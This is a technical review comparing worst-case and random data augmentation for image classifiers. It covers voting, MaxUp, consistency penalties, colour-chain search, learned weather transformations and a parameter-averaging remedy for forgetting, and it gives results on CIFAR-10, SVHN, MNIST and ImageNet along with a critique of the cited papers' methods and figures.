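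Voting can make a network more robust after training. The network classifies ten slightly transformed copies of each test image, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5%, and the most common prediction becomes the label. Since most transformations of an image don't cause errors, the network will often classify a majority of the copies correctly even when it misclassifies the test image itself. On CIFAR-10, voting improved both clean and worst-case accuracy for every network trained on rotations.

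| Training | Clean | Clean, with voting | Worst case | Worst case, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 30 degrees | 90.0% | 92.7% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Random, 40 degrees | 88.8% | 92.5% | 61.7% | 76.5% |
| Worst-of-10, 30 degrees | 91.3% | 93.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| Worst-of-10, 40 degrees | 91.0% | 93.4% | 71.2% | 81.5% |

Voting worked better with the wider training range. Voting can rotate an image that arrives at 30 degrees by another 15, and the resulting 45 degrees is far outside a training range of 30. For a network trained without rotations, voting reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 80.4%, because it replaced upright images with tilted ones.

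Random augmentation with voting and the wider range had higher worst-case accuracy than worst-of-10 training without voting. This moves the extra computation from training to prediction, since each prediction takes ten forward passes. When both methods used voting, worst-case accuracy was still 5 points higher with worst-of-10 training.

On ImageNet, voting raised the clean accuracy of the random-augmentation network from 66.0% to 72.4% and lowered that of the worst-of-10 network from 76.1% to 74.9%. This narrowed the clean gap from about 10 points to 2.5. The random-augmentation network probably saw too few ordinary images in training, since it recognises upright images better after they are rotated. This is another reason to distrust the original gap.

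### Does the extra computation explain the advantage?

With the same amount of computation as worst-of-10 training, random augmentation could train for longer or average the loss over five copies of each image. Neither Engstrom and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues reports such a control. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of updates, but this does not equalise the computation.

Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, measured how much averaging over several augmented copies of each image improves clean accuracy. With only one random copy per image, each training update depends partly on which copy was drawn. Averaging over several copies reduces this noise without changing the objective. They held the batch size fixed to keep the computation per step constant, so a batch of 1,024 contained,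 for example, four copies each of 256 images.

Fort and colleagues used flips and random crops, not rotations. On CIFAR-100, training with four augmented copies of each picture gave 73.7% clean accuracy, compared with 72.1% for one copy after the same number of updates. On ImageNet, eight copies reached 78.6% and one copy at most 77.3%, but the eight-copy run used about twice as much computation. The benefit on CIFAR-100 was smaller when every batch contained 64 different pictures regardless of the number of copies. Sixteen copies then gave 74.3% and one copy 74.1%, with the learning rate and training time tuned for each.

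Averaging can therefore add up to about 1.5 points of clean accuracy, roughly as much as worst-of-10 training gained over random augmentation on CIFAR-10 (1.3 points in one study and 1.9 in the other). Extra computation could plausibly explain that gain. It is less likely to explain the gain of 10 to 13 points in worst-case accuracy, because a less noisy average still gives a transformation that makes up 1% of the set only 1% of the weight. This is inferred from the training objective rather than measured, since Fort and colleagues did not test rotations.

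### MaxUp and clean accuracy

Gong and colleagues designed their worst-of-k method, MaxUp, mainly to improve clean accuracy. Its theoretical motivation is the slope penalty described earlier, which follows in a few steps. Add small random noise $z_i$ to the pixels of an image $x$, independently for each of $m$ copies and with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the loss on a copy is approximately

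$$L(x+z_i) \approx L(x) + g\cdot z_i$$

The term $g\cdot z_i$ is a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers, so it is itself normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. The expected highest loss among the copies is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i L(x+z_i)\right] \approx L(x) + a_m\,\sigma\lVert g\rVert$$

where $a_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The penalty therefore grows slowly with $m$.

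Gong and colleagues combined the method with existing augmentations instead of pixel noise. On CIFAR-100 they used Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image. Training on the worst of four random copies instead of a single random copy raised the accuracy of a mid-sized ResNet-110 from 73.6% to 75.3%. Using the worst of ten raised the accuracy of a larger WideResNet-28-10 from 81.6% to 82.5%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

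Searching more copies for the worst one did not keep improving accuracy. With the worst of twenty copies, ResNet-110 fell back to 74.4%, while the larger network stayed at 82.4%. Gong and colleagues recommend fewer copies for smaller networks. Smaller networks may do worse with many copies because they have less capacity to fit the hardest ones without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

The ImageNet experiments used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Fine-tuning trained networks for a few more epochs on the worst of four such mixtures increased accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. For example, ResNet-50 went from 78.6% to 78.9%, and the most accurate network tested went from 85.6% to 85.8%.

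The slope penalty cannot fully explain these gains, because blanking out a square or pasting in a patch is neither a small change nor one centred on the original image. Gong and colleagues also compared the worst of several copies with a single random copy, not with the average of the same copies, so it is unclear whether the gains depend on taking the maximum. Their gain of 1.6 points for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 is no larger than the gain Fort and colleagues got from averaging four copies with a large batch, though the networks and augmentations differed.

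### Penalising inconsistent predictions

Both random and worst-of-10 augmentation compare the network's prediction for each copy with the correct label. Yang and colleagues add a second comparison, between the predictions for the transformed copy and the original image:

$$\text{loss} = L(\text{copy}) + \lambda\, D(\text{copy},\ \text{original})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty $D$, which measures how much the two predictions differ. In one version, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the network gives label $j$ probability $p_j$ for the original and $p'_j$ for the copy, then

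$$D = \sum_j p'_j \ln\frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for the original image and 60% for a rotated copy, with the rest going to "dog". The penalty is about 0.31. If it gave "cat" 60% for both, the penalty would be zero, even though both predictions would be less confident than they should be. The penalty depends on whether the predictions agree, not on whether they are correct, so the objective still needs the classification loss. Without it, a network could bring the penalty to zero by giving the same answer for every image.

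The copy can be a random one or the worst of ten, so the penalty works with both kinds of augmentation. The table shows the results for the KL version.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst case | SVHN clean | SVHN worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Random with penalty | 89.4% | 73.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
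| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.3% | 76.6% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

On both datasets, random augmentation with the penalty had higher worst-case accuracy than worst-of-10 training without it. It requires no search and takes about twice the computation of an ordinary training step, since it runs a forward and backward pass on both the original and the copy. The penalty also reduced the advantage of worst-of-10 over random augmentation from 12.7 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 7.8 to 1.8 on SVHN. Making the network's predictions consistent therefore achieves much of what the search for hard copies does, with less computation.

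Yang and colleagues picked the value of $\lambda$ with the highest worst-case accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours the penalty in this comparison. The penalty's advantage persisted over a wide range of values, though, so this selection is unlikely to explain it. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased, and random augmentation with the penalty was 2.4 points less accurate on clean images than worst-of-10 without the penalty.

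Using a penalty mattered more than its form. KL divergence usually did somewhat better than the squared difference between the network's raw outputs, but a squared-difference penalty did better in the synthetic experiments in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*.

The best way to find hard transformed images for training differed from the best way to find errors in a finished network. With a squared-difference penalty on CIFAR-10, replacing worst-of-10 with five steps of gradient ascent during training raised worst-case accuracy from 75.7% to 77.7%, even though gradient ascent finds few of the errors that a grid search finds. A network can apparently learn to handle the hardest transformations without training on them at every step.

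Yang and colleagues also compared the penalty with a specialised architecture, G-ResNet44, whose filters repeat at 90-degree rotations and in mirror image. Trained with random rotations, this network reached 71.6% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the ordinary network trained with random augmentation and the penalty, but it was more accurate on clean images, at 93.1%.

### When robustness need not cost clean accuracy

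Pixel-level adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, and in some constructed examples it must do so even with unlimited data. Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to rotations and similar transformations need not lower clean accuracy. Their theorem applies to groups of transformations, such as all rotations of a picture around its centre, in which every transformation can be reversed and any two combine into another member of the group.

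The proof sorts images into sets, each made up of the versions of one image that occur in the data. It makes the following assumptions:

- Every image belongs to exactly one set.
- All versions in a set have the same label, or the same probabilities of each label if the label is uncertain.
- The network is flexible enough to represent any rule that makes one prediction per set.
- The losses are averages over the whole population of images, as if training data were unlimited.

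Call a network consistent if it makes the same prediction for every version in a set. Because the versions share their label probabilities, whatever prediction is best for one is best for all of them. Some consistent network $c$ therefore has the lowest possible clean loss. Its worst-case loss is the same as its clean loss, since no version is harder than another. For any other network $f$, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss, because the unchanged image is one of the versions. Together these facts give

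$$\text{worst}(c) = \text{clean}(c) \le \text{clean}(f) \le \text{worst}(f)$$

So $c$ minimises both losses, and any network that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the clean loss. The converse holds under a further mild condition on the loss if the data include every version in each set. Ordinary training with unlimited data would then be enough to produce a consistent network.

The assumptions can fail for real transformation sets. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a set containing all rotations of a digit would mix two labels. Limiting rotations to 30 degrees avoids this, but the limit is measured from the image as given. A photograph already tilted by 20 degrees can therefore end up at 50, which an upright version could not reach. The sets of neighbouring images then overlap instead of staying separate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a program cannot determine how far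 a given image is already tilted. Their training therefore searches a wider range than the theorem requires and minimises an upper bound on the theorem's worst-case loss.

The SVHN results agree with the theorem. House numbers naturally appear at various angles, and a rotation of up to 30 degrees does not change which digit they show. Worst-of-10 training improved clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.0%. However, random augmentation without a penalty lowered it to 94.0%, so even under favourable conditions, some training methods can reduce clean accuracy when the data are finite.

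On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training slightly reduced clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained on the original images together with the worst-of-10 copies, clean accuracy rose to 93.4%, compared with 92.1% for standard training. On CIFAR-100, it reached 73.0%, compared with 70.2%. Including the original images lowered worst-case accuracy by two to three points relative to training on the worst-of-10 copies alone, but it was still well above that of random augmentation.

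## Does worst-case training help on conditions and datasets never seen?

Volpi and Murino trained classifiers on colour changes, chosen either at random or by an evolutionary search for the most harmful ones, and tested them on datasets not used in training. The search gave higher accuracy than random choice on all six datasets, by 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points. But it also changed how many different transformations the networks trained on and in what order, so harder transformations may not explain the gain. In a later comparison using learned weather and lighting changes, random and worst-of-k training performed almost equally well. For unseen rotations, penalising inconsistent predictions helped more than choosing hard transformations.

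### Colour changes and new datasets

For the digit tests, Volpi and Murino trained small networks on MNIST alone, for a million parameter updates each. Random augmentation applied a random chain of three colour operations to every training image. The two search-based methods instead drew chains from a growing list of harmful ones. One method used evolutionary search to extend the list, while the other tested 100 random chains and added the most harmful. For the object tests, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with chains of five operations.

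The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the spread over six runs for digits and three for CIFAR-10.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Random chains | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 36.5 ± 2.1 | 39.5 ± 1.7 | 47.4 ± 4.8 | 48.9 ± 5.2 |
| MNIST | Synthetic digits | 47.7 ± 1.5 | 60.3 ± 0.5 | 62.0 ± 1.2 | 62.2 ± 1.3 |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 59.0 ± 1.2 | 75.1 ± 1.3 | 81.5 ± 1.6 | 81.6 ± 1.6 |
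| MNIST | USPS | 81.2 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 1.3 | 83.1 ± 1.2 | 84.0 ± 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 46.6 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 0.9 | 52.6 ± 0.7 | 53.4 ± 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 87.2 ± 0.4 | 87.3 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.9 | 87.8 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.6 ± 0.0 | 94.4 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.0 |

MNIST-M shows MNIST digits over patches of colour photographs, and USPS contains digits scanned from envelopes. STL contains photographs from nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set.

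The advantage of searching was largest on SVHN and MNIST-M, whose colours and backgrounds differ most from MNIST's white digits on black. On USPS, which differs from MNIST mainly in the shape of the digits, evolutionary search led random chains by 0.8 points, less than the spread between runs. The lead on CIFAR-10.1 was also too small to be strong evidence of an advantage. The 3.1-point lead on STL is more than three times the spread, though it comes from only three runs per method.

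Random chains alone achieved most of the improvement over ordinary training on synthetic digits, MNIST-M and USPS. On SVHN, they added 3.0 points and evolutionary search added another 9.4. SVHN accuracy also varied about three times as much from run to run with the search as without it. Each run builds its own list of chains, and some lists apparently suit SVHN's house numbers better than others.

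Volpi and Murino also tested the digit networks on two colour alterations from earlier attacks. All the augmented networks labelled at least 99% of negative images correctly, compared with 43.6% for ordinary training. But negatives were not really unseen, because one of the training operations inverts all pixels above a threshold, which produces a negative when the threshold is zero. The other alteration, random shifts in hue and brightness, is a better test. Accuracy on it was 98.5% with random chains, 97.1 ± 1.6% with evolutionary search and 97.9% with ordinary training. These differences are within the spread and are no evidence that harder training chains helped.

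### What the search changed besides difficulty

The search looks for a worst case shared across examples, so the results provide little evidence about per-example methods such as worst-of-10. A stronger search also made little difference. Evolutionary search scored at most 1.5 points higher than random search on any of the new datasets, and lower on CIFAR-10.1.

The methods also differ in how many distinct chains they use. Random augmentation on MNIST draws from about 9.4 million, so a network rarely trains on the same chain twice in a short period. The searched list never has more than about a hundred. It still did better, so having more distinct chains is not enough for good generalisation. Each search targets a weakness that remains after training on the earlier entries, which may make the searched list more useful than a hundred random chains.

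The training schedule also differs. A network with a searched list trains on unchanged images for its first 10,000 updates, then equally on unchanged images and one harmful chain, then equally on three options, and so on. Over a million updates, it trains on unchanged images about 5% of the time, whereas applying three random operations almost never leaves an image unchanged. Either the gradual start or the regular training on unchanged images might help by itself.

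A control could add one random chain to the list every 10,000 updates, without testing how harmful it is. This would remove the search but keep the list's size and gradual start. Volpi and Murino do not report such a run, so their experiments cannot show how much of the gain comes from the difficulty of the chains.

On CIFAR-10, training time is another confound. The searched networks trained for at least 500 epochs, most of them at a high learning rate (the size of each parameter update), while the randomly augmented networks trained for 200. These differences could account for some of the gain on STL. The MNIST networks all received the same number of updates, so longer training cannot explain the gaps on SVHN and MNIST-M.

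### Adversarial examples in feature space

Volpi and Murino also tested an earlier worst-case method, by Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*. It has no list of operations such as brightening. Instead, it changes an image's pixels by gradient ascent, looking for an image $x'$ that maximises

$$L(x') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert z(x') - z(x)\rVert^2$$

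Here $x$ is the original image, and $z$ is its features, the numbers that the network computes just before its label probabilities. The penalty keeps the new image's features close to the original's, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly. The pixels may change a lot, unlike in ordinary pixel-level adversarial training. The method adds the resulting images to the training set, continues training and then searches again.

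In Volpi and Murino's digit tests, worst-case training improved accuracy slightly over ordinary training, by 2.6 points on SVHN, 0.5 on both synthetic digits and MNIST-M, and 0.7 on USPS. Only the SVHN gain exceeded the spread between runs. Random colour chains, which involve no search, scored 15.6 points higher on MNIST-M. On these tests, using transformations that resembled the differences between the datasets mattered much more than choosing hard ones.

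The method looks better in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, which apparently tests it under the abbreviation ADA, although the table cites a different paper for it. Models trained on only the first 10,000 MNIST images averaged 54.6% accuracy on the four other digit datasets with ADA, 49.3% with ordinary training, and 71.8% with random augmentation.

### Heavier snow, haze and rain

Robey and colleagues tested whether training on mild weather prepares a classifier for severe weather. They used CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic sign images that grades each condition from none (level 0) to extreme (level 5). They fitted a learned transformation to unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2. They then trained classifiers on labelled images from level 0 with MRT, their version of worst-of-k, and tested them on levels 3 to 5.

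The comparison networks used ordinary or pixel-level adversarial training on labelled images from levels 0 and 2. The table shows accuracy at levels 3 and 5.

| Condition | Ordinary, level 3 | Pixel-level adversarial, level 3 | MRT, level 3 | Ordinary, level 5 | Pixel-level adversarial, level 5 | MRT, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 82.9% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
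| Haze | 55.2% | 83.8% | 83.9% | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 87.9% | 84.7% | 90.5% | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

At level 5, MRT was 8 to 17 points more accurate than the better comparison network, even though that network had labelled examples of mild weather and MRT did not. The gap was generally smaller at level 3, which is closer to the level 2 images used in training.

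This is good evidence that a learned transformation can help with stronger versions of the same condition. But neither comparison network used the learned transformation, so the result doesn't show whether choosing the worst case helps. Testing that would require a comparison with MDA, which applies the same transformation at random, and the severity experiment did not include MDA.

Robey and colleagues compare MRT, MDA and the gradient-based MAT in 16 other tests. In nine, the transformation was learned from one dataset and the classifier was trained on another. In the other seven, both used the same dataset, and the transformation model had access to unlabelled images of the target condition. The classifier's labelled data therefore did not include the target conditions, but the learned transformations imitated them.

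Averaged over all 16 tests, accuracy was 74.4% for MRT, 74.1% for MDA and 71.3% for MAT, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. MRT beat MDA in eight tests, lost in seven and tied in one. Learning the transformation improved accuracy by about 17 points, and replacing random settings with MRT's search added only 0.3 points. This small gain is unsurprising if MRT followed its pseudocode, which selects the hardest of k batches rather than the hardest copy of each image.

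MAT's results are more informative because MAT does search separately for each image. It had the highest accuracy in five tests and the lowest in nine. When images changed from dark to bright, MAT reached 64.8% on traffic signs, compared with 48.3% for MDA, but only 52.2% on house numbers, compared with 69.5% for MDA.

Even these large differences may not be reliable. The experiment that varied k included the same house-number test, but there MRT with ten draws scored 82.6% instead of 70.9%, and MAT with ten steps scored 75.7% instead of 52.2%. Robey and colleagues do not explain these discrepancies, which are much larger than most of the differences between their methods, and they report no spread over runs for either set of results.

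Raising k from 20 to 50 lowered accuracy for all three methods. Robey and colleagues suggest using MRT or MDA when conditions vary widely, and MAT for a single difficult condition. They also observe that MRT and MDA, the two sampling methods, were generally more robust than MAT.

Random settings also helped with unfamiliar combinations. Robey and colleagues chained two learned transformations, such as one for contrast and one for fog, and tested MDA on images that had both conditions. Accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2% for contrast with fog and from 50.3% to 58.8% for brightness with fog. They report no worst-case method for this test, so it is unclear whether choosing hard combinations would have worked better.

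Their results on ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark, also use MDA and cover only 50 classes. MDA outperformed ordinary training on all five corruptions tested. The transformation model had trained on the same corruption applied to ten other classes, so only the classes were new.

The comparison with AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered copies of each picture, may be unreliable. AugMix's accuracy was 29.1% on fog and 29.5% on frost, but only 1.1% on snow, 0.7% on contrast and 0.6% on brightness, where random guessing among 50 classes would give 2%. The correct label was among its five most probable labels for 5% to 8% of images in those three groups, below the 10% expected from guessing. Even a weak method should do about as well as guessing, so these scores suggest a fault in the training or in the matching of outputs to labels. They do not show that MDA beats AugMix by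 30 points or more.

### Separating hard transformations from consistent predictions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, tested worst-case selection with and without the squared-difference penalty for inconsistent predictions. They compared four kinds of training:

- Fixed extreme adds a copy of each image with one transformation at the end of the range, such as a 60-degree rotation.
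- Fixed extreme with penalty also penalises differences between the outputs for the two versions.
- Worst case tries every transformation in a small set and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- Worst case with penalty compares the outputs for the original and that hardest copy.

None of these is average-case augmentation, because the transformation is fixed. But the comparison does show whether searching at every step is better than picking an extreme transformation in advance.

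For rotations, the set contained clockwise turns of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on these angles and on turns of up to 60 degrees in the other direction. They summarise the results with one average over all the angles. Averaging the two directions separately gives a very different picture:

| Training | Angles in the training set | Angles in the other direction |
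|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.4% | 37.9% |
| Fixed extreme | 72.2% | 39.4% |
| Fixed extreme with penalty | 80.3% | 49.4% |
| Worst case | 84.6% | 38.2% |
| Worst case with penalty | 88.3% | 49.7% |

On the training angles, searching for the worst case added 12.4 points without the consistency penalty and 8.0 with it. On angles in the other direction, which were absent from training, the search made almost no difference, while the penalty added at least 10 points with or without the search.

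A specialised architecture, the Equivariant Transformer Network, averaged 56.5% in the unseen direction without any of these augmentations, higher than all five networks in the table. Worst-case training with the penalty beat it overall only because it scored higher on the training angles. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, a 2022 version of the work, lowered the architecture's overall average from 63.6% to 56.9%, so its lead in the unseen direction may have been smaller than the original figures suggest.

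Wang and colleagues ran six smaller tests of transformations outside the training set. For texture, they removed more fine detail than in training. For rotation, they again turned images in the opposite direction from training. For contrast, they trained on darkened, low-contrast and negative images and tested on similar images with added brightness. They turned off standard aids such as random cropping, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low in all the tests.

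| Test outside the training set | Ordinary | Fixed extreme | Fixed extreme with penalty | Worst case | Worst case with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, texture | 94.6% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, rotation | 89.1% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 59.8% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, contrast | 29.9% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 46.5% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, texture | 30.8% | 55.8% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 46.3% | 51.0% | 44.1% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
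| CIFAR-10, contrast | 26.1% | 37.3% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 47.9% |

Without the penalty, searching for the worst case did worse than the fixed extreme in four of the six tests. On rotated MNIST digits, it was 29 points less accurate than ordinary training. With the penalty, the search did better than the fixed extreme in four tests, but by less than three points each time. It did worse in the two contrast tests, by 17 and 7 points.

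The penalty may not fully explain why worst-case training works better with it. Adding the penalty also makes the network process each original image as well as its hardest copy, whereas worst-case training without it may hardly use the originals. On MNIST, worst-case training on contrast changes reduced clean accuracy to 84.0% in one set of results and 53.6% in another, so the training seems to have been unstable. Worst-case training with original images but no penalty would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of the original images.

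Wang and colleagues suspect that the worst-case search got stuck in the CIFAR-10 contrast experiment. It usually chose copies with a quarter of the original contrast, which are hard to recognise, and chose half-contrast copies only about 10% to 15% as often. For texture and rotation, it chose all the transformations about equally often. If one transformation is always the hardest, worst-case training amounts to training on that one extreme, which may be less useful than the transformation a person would pick.

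The form of the penalty also mattered. Replacing squared differences with absolute ones raised accuracy in the unseen CIFAR-10 contrast test from 55.3% to 73.3%. A penalty based on KL divergence left one MNIST network at 9.8% accuracy, no better than guessing. This shows that the KL penalty can make training fail, but it does not contradict Yang and colleagues' good results with it, since they used different networks and training schedules.

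### Consistency beyond accuracy

Two copies of an image can receive the same correct label even if the network's outputs for them differ greatly. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a test of invariance. They take all test images with one label and apply each of $t$ transformations to every image. For each copy, they find the $t$ copies with the most similar outputs and calculate what share of them come from the same original image. They average this share over all copies and labels.

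For example, with five rotations of a handwritten 7, an invariance score of 100% means the nearest outputs all belong to rotations of that same 7. If only two of the five do, and the others come from different 7s, the score is 40%. For MNIST rotations, the fixed extreme gave 93.6% worst-case accuracy but an invariance score of only 58.3%. Worst-case training with the penalty raised these to 98.8% and 92.9%.

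An accurate classifier can have a low score. If it gave the same correct output for every 7, for example, the test could not match copies to their originals. The score is more useful for understanding what the penalty does than for predicting accuracy. Accuracy on the unseen transformations is more direct evidence of generalisation.

The 2022 version also tests transformations between those used in training. Its CIFAR-10 networks trained only on upright images and 60-degree rotations, then were tested on each image at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The share of images classified correctly at every angle was 15.3% with ordinary training, 49.0% with the fixed 60-degree extreme and 51.1% after adding the squared-difference penalty. Training on both ends of the range therefore still left many errors at the angles in between, and the penalty reduced them only slightly.

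### New kinds of picture

Wang and colleagues also trained on ImageNet with their contrast transformations and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same thousand classes. Accuracy was 12.0% with ordinary training, 13.6% with the fixed extreme and 14.3% with worst-case training. Adding the penalty raised the last two to 14.1% and 14.9%. Worst-case training was therefore 0.7 to 0.8 points more accurate than the fixed extreme, and the penalty added about half a point to each.

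These gains are small but consistent, and the test data were new. The 2022 version adds a competing method, Representation Self-Challenging, which reached 16.1%. It leaves the training images unchanged but suppresses the features the network relies on most, which forces the network to find other evidence for the label.

In an easier nine-class task, the 2022 version reports accuracy on sketches of 41.1% for ordinary training, 42.5% for the fixed extreme with penalty and 43.2% for the worst case with penalty. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them, the same three methods reached 24.9%, 28.0% and 28.8%. The transformations altered only texture. Searching for the hardest transformation again improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over a fixed extreme.

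The 2020 results on ImageNet-C are inconsistent. The summary attributes the best error score, 64.6, to worst-case training with the penalty, but the detailed results attribute it to worst-case training without the penalty and give 73.9 for the version with it. The 2022 version repeats the summary's label. It is therefore unclear from these scores which part of the method helped.

### What the error bound covers

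The 2022 version also derives an upper bound on worst-case error. With high probability, and under several assumptions, it states that

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{clean training error} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i')\rVert_1 + \phi$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the list of label probabilities for training image $i$, and $x_i'$ is the copy of that image with the highest loss. The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The term $\phi$ accounts for the difference between the training images and the whole population, and shrinks as the number of training images grows.

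Worst-case error exceeds clean error by at most the share of images on which some transformation turns a right answer into a wrong one. The argument assumes that whenever this happens, the probability of the correct label falls by a factor of at least $e$, about 2.72. Cross-entropy loss therefore rises by at least 1 on each of these images, so their share is no larger than the mean rise in loss. The argument then bounds the rise in loss by the change in the probabilities, so making predictions consistent should reduce worst-case error.

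The formula needs two corrections to be useful. First, it should average the differences over all images instead of adding them up. With 50,000 images and a mean difference of 0.01, the sum is 500, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Second, the last step assumes that the correct label has a probability of at least 1 after the worst transformation. The model would then have to be completely certain of the right answer on every copy, which leaves no errors to bound.

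Both problems disappear if one averages over images and assumes instead that the correct label's probability never falls below some number $c$. The loss then changes at most $1/c$ times as fast as the probability, which gives

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{clean training error} + \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i')\rVert_1 + \phi$$

If clean training error is 5%, the mean difference is 0.02 and $c$ is 0.1, the bound is 25% plus $\phi$. This is at least informative, but $c$ can be tiny for a network that makes confident mistakes, which makes the bound useless again.

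Even the corrected bound covers only transformations in the set searched during training. A network could satisfy it for clockwise rotations and fail on every anticlockwise one. The bound gives a reason to penalise inconsistency within the set, but it does not explain the better experimental results in the unseen direction.

### Does random augmentation fail through forgetting?

*Dealing with the Evil Twins* attributes the weaker generalisation of random augmentation to forgetting, caused by the variety of its transformations.

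The paper measures variety by entropy, which depends on how evenly a method spreads its choices over the available transformations:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of choosing transformation $i$. Random augmentation gives each of $n$ transformations the same probability, which gives the highest possible entropy, $\ln n$. Any method that favours some transformations has lower entropy. In the earlier example with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 4.0, a method that chooses each transformation with probability proportional to $e^{\text{loss}}$ would pick the hardest one 91% of the time. Entropy would fall from 1.61 to 0.41, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.5 transformations instead of five.

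However, this calculation treats all transformations as equally different from one another, so rotations of 29 and 30 degrees add as much entropy as a rotation and a change of colour. It also describes only one image at one moment in training. The hardest transformation differs between images and changes as the network learns, so worst-case training can cover much more of the set over time than the entropy of a single choice suggests.

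In the paper's demonstration of forgetting, a network trained on MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees is retrained on another angle, then tested again at 45 degrees. Its accuracy at 45 degrees was 98.5% after retraining on an angle 10 degrees away, 92.1% for 30 degrees away, 53.2% for 60 and 25.2% for 90. The share of parameters that training on the two angles would change in opposite directions rose from 26% to 34%.

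Ordinary random augmentation mixes many angles in every batch, so if one update worsens performance at an angle, the next few can restore it. The experiment instead trained on one angle and then stopped using it, so it probably overstates the forgetting in normal training.

The theoretical argument has a related weakness, because it relies on the assumption that targeted methods shift pixel values less than random ones do. Each transformation is modeled as a shift in pixel values, and larger, more variable shifts are shown to make the gradients for the original and transformed images disagree more. The assumption may hold for methods that keep images close to the original, but a search for the hardest rotation will often select a large one, so by the same argument worst-case training could cause more gradient conflict than random training.

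The proposed remedy saves a snapshot of the network's parameters at regular intervals. At the next interval, it finds the 80% of parameters that have changed most since the snapshot and replaces each with the average of its old and new values. A parameter that moved from 0.2 to 0.6 would go back to 0.4. Replay, an alternative, stores earlier transformed images and trains on them again, but it worked well only when the memory held more than half of those images.

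The table shows average accuracy on datasets not used in training. The digit networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images. For PACS, networks train on photographs and are tested on art, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home uses a similar setup with household objects. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places.

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Random | Random with replay | Random with averaging | Best competing method |
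|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 49.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| PACS | 46.4% | 49.5% | 52.2% | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| Office-Home | 53.9% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| VLCS | 76.9% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 20.6% | 23.2% | 24.0% | 26.1% | 24.4% |

Random augmentation alone reduced accuracy on Office-Home and VLCS by about four points. With parameter averaging, it outperformed ordinary training on all five benchmarks and at least matched the best competing method. It needs no search at every step, so it takes much less computation than most worst-case methods. The digits figure is 78.0% in the paper's text but 78.9% in its table, which matches the average of the four individual scores.

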